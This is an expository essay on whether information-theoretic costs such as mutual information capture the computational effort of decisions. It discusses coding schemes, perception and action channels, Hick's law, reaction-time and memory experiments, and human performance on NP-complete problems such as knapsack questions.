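When a decision has many parts, it is harder to keep both the message and the computation small. Suppose a route has 300 junctions, the sender knows the better turn at each, and the policy takes it with probability 0.9. If left and right are equally likely to be better, independently at each junction, I is 0.531 bits per junction, or 159 bits in total. The sender could treat each junction separately, as the friend did with the four routes. With probability 0.2 the shared numbers determine the turn, and otherwise the sender transmits one bit.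 This is fast but uses an average of 0.8 bits per junction, or 240 bits for the route. A single code for the whole route needs at most about 170 bits, but choosing from a list of complete routes means examining an average of at least 1.8³⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁷⁶, routes.

*SoftBinary Coding* (Ozyilkan, Sriramu et al., 2026) avoids this choice for long lists of independent yes-or-no outputs. It uses polar codes, originally designed to correct transmission errors, to recombine the outputs so that nearly every new bit carries either almost a full bit of information about the state or almost none. A simple scheme that sends corrections to a shared guess is efficient for both kinds. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of outputs, and the message length per junction approaches 0.531 bits as the list gets longer. An earlier version required both outputs to be equally common, but this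 one also works when, for example, left is the better turn at most junctions, and the junctions can differ from one another.

### Waiting for a long block

Claude Shannon's theorems made mutual information the standard measure of communication, but they concern long blocks of messages. If the driver's friend collected 1,000 morning reports and sent one message about all of them, the message would need at most 656 bits, or 0.656 bits per morning. This is just above the mutual information of 0.643 bits and well below the 1.2 bits for separate messages.

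However, the driver couldn't choose the first morning's route until the friend had heard the last morning's report. If each draw were a list of 1,000 routes, the friend's search would also take at least 2.8¹⁰⁰⁰ draws on average, or about 10⁴⁴⁷. Shannon's theorems establish that codes of the right length exist, but they don't cover how many steps an encoder takes to use one or how long decisions have to wait. Noisy links add a similar delay, because transmitting almost without errors at close to full capacity generally also requires long blocks.

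*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* acknowledges that coding in blocks "is not an option" for an agent that must act at every step. It suggests that designers can often choose a channel that suits the agent's task. For the dial, they could choose a wire that adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gauge's signal. This noise would supply the randomness the policy requires, with no encoder and no delay. Mutual information is an exact measure in this case because the physical channel and the policy are the same.

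### Work at either end of the link

An underwater vehicle that gets its readings over a slow acoustic link may spend far longer waiting for them than computing. In that case, mutual information is a reasonable quantity to penalize. The argument doesn't extend to the computation done before or after transmission.

Suppose sensors read a logical formula, and a sign at the other end of a link must light up if the formula is satisfiable. Naming one of 300 variables, with or without a "not", takes about 9.2 bits, so a formula with 1,200 clauses of three such terms takes about 33,000 bits. The whole formula has to cross the link if the computer that solves it is next to the sign, but only one bit has to cross if the computer is next to the sensors. In both cases the computer does the same work, and the mutual information between formula and action is at most 1 bit. The number of bits sent therefore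 doesn't reflect the work. That number is also the same for a one-way permutation and its inverse, although the inverse is much harder to compute.

Mutual information can also greatly underestimate the communication needed when no single place has the whole state. Suppose one station detects jams in the inbound lanes of 20 roads and another detects jams in the outbound lanes. The first station sends a message to the second, which lights a sign if the number of roads jammed in both directions is odd. The action is one bit, so its mutual information with the 40 readings is at most 1 bit. But the message must identify all 20 inbound readings. If two different sets of inbound readings produced the same message, and the only outbound jam was on a road where they differed, the two sets would require different answers and the second station couldn't tell which to give. So when all sets of inbound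 readings are equally likely, the message takes at least 20 bits on average.

Genewein and colleagues accept that mutual information is only a lower bound for any implementation and can't by itself be used to analyse a specific one. They propose giving a less efficient implementation a higher price per bit rather than more bits. This works for comparing two machines that follow the same policy, but not for comparing an easy 1-bit policy with a hard 1-bit policy on the same machine, because the prices would have to differ by as much as the running times do. A modeller would need to know the running times to set the prices, so the mutual information would add nothing.

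### Which channel should incur the cost?

Most agents form some internal representation X of the state before they act, so there are at least two channels to charge for. Genewein and colleagues give each its own price, c₁ for perception and c₂ for action:

expected utility − c₁ I(S; X) − c₂ I(X; A)

The data-processing inequality implies that both information terms are at least I(S; A), but they can be much larger and need not be equal. If the computer next to the sign represents the entire formula before solving it, I(S; X) is about 33,000 bits when all such formulas are equally likely, while I(X; A) is at most 1 bit. If the computer next to the sensors solves the formula first and passes on only the answer, both terms are at most 1 bit. A penalty on perception is therefore much larger for the first design, while a penalty on action is the same for both. Neither penalty includes the time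 needed to solve the formula.

The penalties per bit of information on the perception and action channels also interact. In a simulation by Genewein and colleagues, an animal meets others of nine sizes. It can hunt the small and medium ones and should flee from the large ones. When both penalties are low, its perception uses about 2 bits, mainly to tell the small animals apart and to separate medium from large. It doesn't distinguish among the large ones, because it flees from all of them. When the penalty on the action channel is ten times as high, the animal stops distinguishing small prey from medium prey, although the penalty on perception hasn't changed. Raising the penalty on perception instead also leaves the animal distinguishing little more than predators from prey. Someone who saw only that the animal treated all its prey alike might not be able to tell which channel had the higher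 penalty.

This weakens one of the original attractions of the information cost, that an observer can calculate it from choice probabilities without knowing anything about the brain or machine. An observer can still calculate I(S; A) this way, but it is only a lower bound on the information each channel carries. The actual amounts depend on X, which the observer can't determine from the policy.

Memory adds another channel. One version of the model in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* penalizes all the information that passes from an agent's sensors and old memory to its action and new memory. If an agent made one decision per second and held a 20-bit fact for an hour, the penalty would count at least 72,000 bits, even if the agent stored the fact in a notebook and did nothing with it.

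## Do human response times and errors follow the information cost?

Psychologists were comparing decision times with amounts of information long before anyone proposed an information cost for policies. In a choice reaction task, a person watches a panel of lights, each with its own key, and presses the right key as soon as a light comes on. Merkel showed in 1885 that people respond more slowly when more lights are in use, and in 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick described the increase with a logarithm. Teichner and Krebs (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance IV*, a review of such experiments, give Hick's formula for N equally likely signals as

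time = a log₂(N + 1)

Here a is the response time with only one possible signal, and the added 1 represents uncertainty about when the signal will come. A common alternative is a + b log₂ N, where b is the extra milliseconds per bit.

If the signals are equally likely and the person always presses the right key, the mutual information between signal and key is log₂ N. It is 1 bit for two lights, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight, so each doubling of the number of lights adds one bit to the mutual information and b milliseconds to the response time. This is the conversion reading with a fixed time per bit.

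But the law doesn't establish that processing information takes the time. Hick considered one explanation in which people run a series of yes-or-no tests, each ruling out half of the remaining lights. The number of tests would then equal the number of bits, so response time would track both equally well. Adding lights also gives people more pairs of light and key to remember, which could also slow their responses.

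Later experimenters varied the frequency of the signals and the number of keys separately from the number of lights. Some of their results fit the information cost. People respond faster to frequent signals, and pressing the key for a frequent signal has a lower divergence from a person's overall action frequencies. The divergence is 1 bit if the light comes on in half the trials and 3 bits if it comes on in one in eight. Teichner and Krebs also describe an experiment by Morin, Forrin and Archer with four signals and between one and four keys. The number of keys seemed to affect response time most, as expected if time depended on the mutual information between signal and key.

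Two other results in the review don't fit. Broadbent and Gregory found that people responded more slowly to a signal that appeared on 75 per cent of trials when it was one of four signals than when it was one of two, although pressing its key has a divergence of 0.415 bits in both cases. La Berge and Tweedy used three signals and two keys, and each key was correct on half the trials. Every correct response therefore has a divergence of 1 bit, but response times still depended on how often each signal appeared.

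### Choosing how accurately to respond

People can also change the mutual information of their responses by answering more or less carefully, even when the task stays the same. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) reports four experiments on this choice. Participants saw one picture at a time and pressed a key. Each picture had one best key. In the first three experiments, that key earned a reward with probability 0.75, and any other key earned it with probability 0.25. Participants learned the best keys in training rounds before the test.

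Liu and colleagues assume that people choose the mutual information I that maximises net reward per second:

[V(I) − cost(I)] / [response time(I) + pause]

V(I) is the highest average reward per trial that a policy can earn when its mutual information is I. The cost is mental effort, and the pause is the time before the next picture. Response time was expected to rise by a fixed amount per bit, as it would if the brain read out a code at a constant rate.

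The length of the pause should then affect how carefully people answer. Suppose a participant could improve their accuracy by taking 0.6 seconds per answer instead of 0.5. They would complete 17 per cent fewer trials without a pause, but only 4 per cent fewer with a two-second pause, so the extra time is more likely to be worthwhile when there is a pause.

Participants behaved as predicted in all four experiments. The mutual information between picture and key was higher when the pauses were longer, when there were more pictures and when the rewards were larger. Response time increased with mutual information for most participants, and a straight line described the relationship well. However, participants consistently used less information than would have maximised their reward per second if the only drawback of thinking were the time it took.

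Liu and colleagues therefore compared three models: one with no mental cost, one with a cost proportional to I, and one that adds a term in I² to that cost. The last three columns of the table show how well each model predicts data it was not fitted to, and higher numbers are better.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | No mental cost | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | pauses of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
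| 2 | 99 | 2, 4 or 6 pictures, always 6 keys | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 3 | 153 | 2, 6 or 7 pictures, with as many keys as pictures | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| 4 | 119 | a top reward of 0.025 or 2.5 cents | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The quadratic model did best every time. This supports mutual information as the variable that determines mental cost, but it counts against the usual information cost, which rises by the same amount with each bit, as in the linear model. If the cost were purely quadratic, the second bit would add three times as much as the first.

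In the fourth experiment, each trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds, so participants gained nothing by answering quickly. They still used less information than they could have, which suggests that the mental cost is separate from the cost of time. The quadratic model also had its largest lead in this experiment, but the comparison relied on an extra assumption about how much participants valued a correct answer when the reward was low. A whole low-reward block put less than one cent at stake, so people who cared only about money should have ignored the pictures. Participants didn't ignore them, and Liu and colleagues got a good fit by setting the subjective value of a correct answer to 75 per cent of its value in the high-reward condition. They had registered their behavioural predictions in advance, but the analysis of mental costs came afterwards.

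None of these experiments separates information from computation, because the participant's main work is to recall which key goes with which picture. Participants who take longer to recall the key are right more often, which raises the mutual information. In the first and fourth experiments, the number of pictures stayed the same, so any measure that rises with accuracy would also have risen with response time. In the second and third, adding pictures increased both the available information and the number of pairs to memorise. Liu and colleagues attribute the mental cost in these tasks to memorising the pairs and call for studies with tasks that depend less on memory.

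### More pictures than keys

An experimenter can partly separate mutual information from the number of memorised pairs by adding pictures without adding keys. Collins and Frank published such an experiment in 2012. Their 78 participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. The right key always earned a reward, and each picture appeared 9 to 15 times.

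People learn which key goes with each picture more slowly when there are more pictures, which psychologists call the set-size effect. For three pictures, each with its own key, a perfect policy has a mutual information of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For six pictures, two to a key, a perfect policy has the same mutual information, although the table of picture-key pairs has twice as many entries. If mutual information were the limited resource, the larger set would therefore be no harder to learn.

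Fang and Sims reanalysed these data in *Computationally Rational Reinforcement Learning*. They calculated that the mutual information of the best policy was almost constant across set sizes, while that of the policies people learned fell as the sets grew. If people had a fixed limit on mutual information, theirs would have stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues had found that mutual information rose as they added pictures, but in their experiments every picture had its own key.

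Fang and Sims propose that representing the picture also has an information cost. In their model, a person sometimes mistakes one picture for another, and the total is the information between the picture and its representation plus the information between the representation and the key. The first term can keep growing with the number of pictures, and its maximum for a set of six is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. In one version of the model, the total levelled off at about 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) in the larger sets, as it would if people had reached a fixed capacity.

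The model comparison supports this proposal less strongly than the levelling-off does. Fang and Sims report a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 26,300 for a model with one weight on information cost for all set sizes, and 25,890 for a model with a separate weight for each. Adding the cost of representation lowered it to 25,785, but that model also has a separate weight for each set size. Letting the weight vary therefore accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, and it doesn't explain why larger sets are harder.

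The number of stored pairs could also explain these results. Six pairs take up more memory than three, and with six pictures a person waits longer, on average, before seeing the same one again, so there is more time to forget it. The information in the representation and the number of pairs both grow with the number of pictures, so these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues point out that mutual information is zero both for a participant who always presses the same key and for one who ignores the picture and presses one of four keys at random, even though the second has to keep several actions in mind. They also cite studies in which response time depended both on how far a choice departed from a person's overall action frequencies and on how much randomness remained in the choice once the person had seen the picture. Mutual information doesn't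 include the second factor, so researchers had to add it separately to predict response times.

They add a penalty for this remaining randomness H, measured in bits, so the cost becomes I + ηH, where η is at least 0 and less than 1. If η is 0.1, the person who chooses among four keys at random has a cost of 0.2 bits, and the one who always presses the same key has a cost of 0. They present no new data and leave it to later experiments to test whether the extra parameter is justified.

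### Changing the rule but not the information

Response time can depend on the rule connecting lights to buttons, even when the amount of information is the same. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* reports a pilot experiment with six people aged 25 to 30. Their response time rose by 31 milliseconds per bit when they pressed the button that lit up, and by 68 milliseconds per bit when they pressed the button opposite, as if reflected in a mirror down the middle of the panel. With eight buttons, both rules have a mutual information of 3 bits, but going from one button to eight adds about 93 milliseconds under the first rule and about 204 under the second.

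With some rules, response time barely increases with the number of options. In 1959 Leonard asked people to rest their fingers on keys that could vibrate and to press whichever one did. They took about as long with eight keys as with two. *Choice and stimulus–response compatibility affect duration of response selection* (Dassonville, Lewis and colleagues, 1999) describes the same exception for reaching. The number of possible targets doesn't affect response time when people reach towards the target, but it does when the response matches the target less naturally.

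Eye movements are an even clearer exception. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name*, summarise earlier experiments in which the time to start an eye movement did not depend at all on the number of possible movements. People were no faster even when they knew in advance which movement to make. Teichner and Krebs report a slope of nearly zero for another familiar task, reading numerals aloud, in first- and third-grade children, though the results varied considerably between children.

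Practice can reduce the slope too. Mowbray and Rhoades ran two-choice and four-choice tasks for 45,000 trials, and response times were still improving at the end. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites findings that Hick's law holds only for unpractised people, and that well-trained people respond equally fast regardless of the number of choices. Training does not change the mutual information of a correct policy.

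The psychologist A. T. Welford doubted some of the evidence about practice because most studies that varied the number of signals hadn't controlled how many times people responded to each one. Over 1,000 trials, a group with two signals practises each one 500 times, but a group with eight practises each one only 125 times. Part of the usual slope could therefore reflect unequal practice. This makes the time per bit harder to estimate, but it doesn't make the information cost a better predictor, because the cost has no term for practice.

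Welford also suggested that the slope might vanish after enough practice because each signal could have its own "wired in" path to its response, with all the paths operating in parallel. Response time would then stay the same as the number of choices grew, but memory use would increase because the brain would have to store a connection for each signal.

A defender of the information cost could again include well-practised rules in the default policy, which would predict a slope of zero. This is plausible for pressing a vibrating key, but it is circular if the response times are the only evidence of which rules have become part of people's default. It also doesn't help if the information cost is the mutual information, because training leaves that unchanged.

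Another reply is that practice and natural rules increase the capacity of the channel between signal and response, so that each bit takes less time. But as with a separate rate per bit for each machine, the number of bits then predicts nothing until someone measures the speed for each rule and level of practice. In these experiments, response times changed with the rule or the amount of practice while the amount of information stayed the same.

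### Planning a route through a maze

Most choice reaction tasks involve little computation beyond recalling or applying a simple rule. Solving a maze takes some planning, and a researcher can count the steps a standard program needs to solve it. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* uses such counts in an experiment with 50 people and 50 mazes, each on a 9-by-9 grid. Each maze appeared all at once, and the researchers measured how long people took to make their first move.

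The planning cost was the best of eight possible predictors of response time. It is the total divergence from a uniform default over all the squares in a person's predicted plan. Removing it from the statistical model worsened the fit by 37.7, compared with 24.1 for the number of rounds that one standard planning method needs and 18.6 for the number of squares that another method, A* search, has to consider. Both counts therefore helped to predict response time even when the model already included the planning cost.

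The divergence of the first move alone scored only 0.8, too little to distinguish from chance. Yet this is the information cost that Ortega and colleagues' theory assigns to the choice people were making. The total over all squares predicts better, but it depends on a plan in the person's head, so it can't be calculated from observed choices. The researchers instead calculated the best plan given a penalty on the divergence. The experiment also somewhat favoured the planning cost, because the researchers had selected mazes that covered a wide range of planning costs. Even so, the planning cost explained only 12 per cent of the variation in average log response time between mazes.

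In a second experiment, with 60 people, the researchers sometimes moved the player without warning to another part of the maze. The divergence between the best plans before and after the move predicted how long people took to respond, while the counts of search steps did not. But the divergence's score dropped from 24.7 to 4.8 once the researchers accounted for how far the player had jumped, and the distance scored 15.8. Some of the delay may therefore come from finding the player on the screen rather than from planning.

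*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) assumes a link between divergence and response time instead of testing it. It defines an agent's response time in a state as a constant plus a multiple of the divergence between the agent's policy in that state and its overall action frequencies. Wu and Sims chose the constant and the multiplier arbitrarily and simulated agents learning to cross grids with holes and cliffs. The simulated response times are longer near dangerous squares because the agents' policies are more specific there. An experimenter could look for the same pattern in people, but the simulations don't provide evidence for it.

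### Hard questions with a one-bit answer

The most direct test keeps the information in the correct answer constant and varies the computation needed to find it. Yes-or-no questions from NP-complete problems, such as the knapsack problem, make this possible. In the knapsack problem, a person is given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must say whether some selection stays within a weight limit and reaches a target value.

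Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, gave 56 of these questions to 20 people in a brain scanner. Participants saw the items for three seconds before the weight limit and target appeared. They then had 22 seconds to work on the question and two seconds to answer. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the target as a share of the items' total value. The answer is almost always yes when the share is very low and almost always no when it is very high. Programs need the most steps on average in between, where about half of the random questions have the answer yes.

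The right answer was yes for half of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, so in both groups answering correctly has a divergence of 1 bit from a coin toss and a mutual information of 1 bit. But participants did worse on the hard questions. They were right 78 per cent of the time overall, and their odds of being right were about three times as high on easy questions as on hard ones, which corresponds to roughly 87 per cent correct on easy questions and 69 per cent on hard ones.

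The information cost might still apply to the answers people gave, rather than to perfect ones. If errors are equally common in both directions, 87 per cent accuracy gives a mutual information of about 0.44 bits, and the 69 per cent accuracy on hard questions gives about 0.11 bits. By this measure, the hard questions should have been less demanding, but the brain scans suggest they were more demanding. In the last quarter of the working time, hard questions produced more activity in several regions, including the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to demanding tasks.

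Because everyone had the same 22 seconds, this experiment couldn't measure how long people would choose to work. Earlier experiments on two other NP-complete problems did measure this. One group had up to 110 seconds to decide whether a formula with five variables was satisfiable. Each clause appeared as a light bulb, and participants could flip switches to try to light them all. Another group had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given limit. In both tasks, people took longer on questions from the hard range, by about 16 seconds for the formulas and 5 seconds for the routes, and answered them less accurately.

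The number of clauses also affected response time, because formulas with more clauses took longer to read. Questions from the hard range still took longer to answer after the researchers controlled for this.

In Liu and colleagues' picture tasks, slower responses carried more information about the picture. In the problems considered here, by contrast, people spent more time on hard questions, but their answers carried less information about the correct one. An information cost can explain both patterns only if the cost per bit depends on how hard the answer is to compute.

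Garrido-Pérez and colleagues' extra term doesn't solve this problem. When people answer yes half the time, the mutual information is 1 − H, so the total cost with the extra term is 1 − (1 − η)H. Since η is less than 1, this total still falls as the answers become more random, so it is lower for the hard questions than for the easy ones.

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* calls it an open empirical question whether people find the same questions hard as programs do, since nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. People could have used methods for which different questions were hard, or given up on every question after the same amount of time.

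A defender could again count settings of the variables instead of yes-or-no answers. Five variables have 32 settings, so finding the only one that satisfies a formula corresponds to 5 bits, and finding any one of eight corresponds to 2 bits. The data support this measure for questions whose answer is yes. When there were more solutions, people were more accurate in all three tasks, including the knapsack problem, and finished sooner in the two that recorded working time.

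When the answer is no, there is no solution, so this count of bits is undefined. Yet some of these questions were harder than others. In the route task, people took longer and made more mistakes when the limit was just below the length of the shortest possible route than when it was far below it. Trying routes at random would not explain this difference, so people must have had some way to rule out many routes at once, which was harder when the limit was close.
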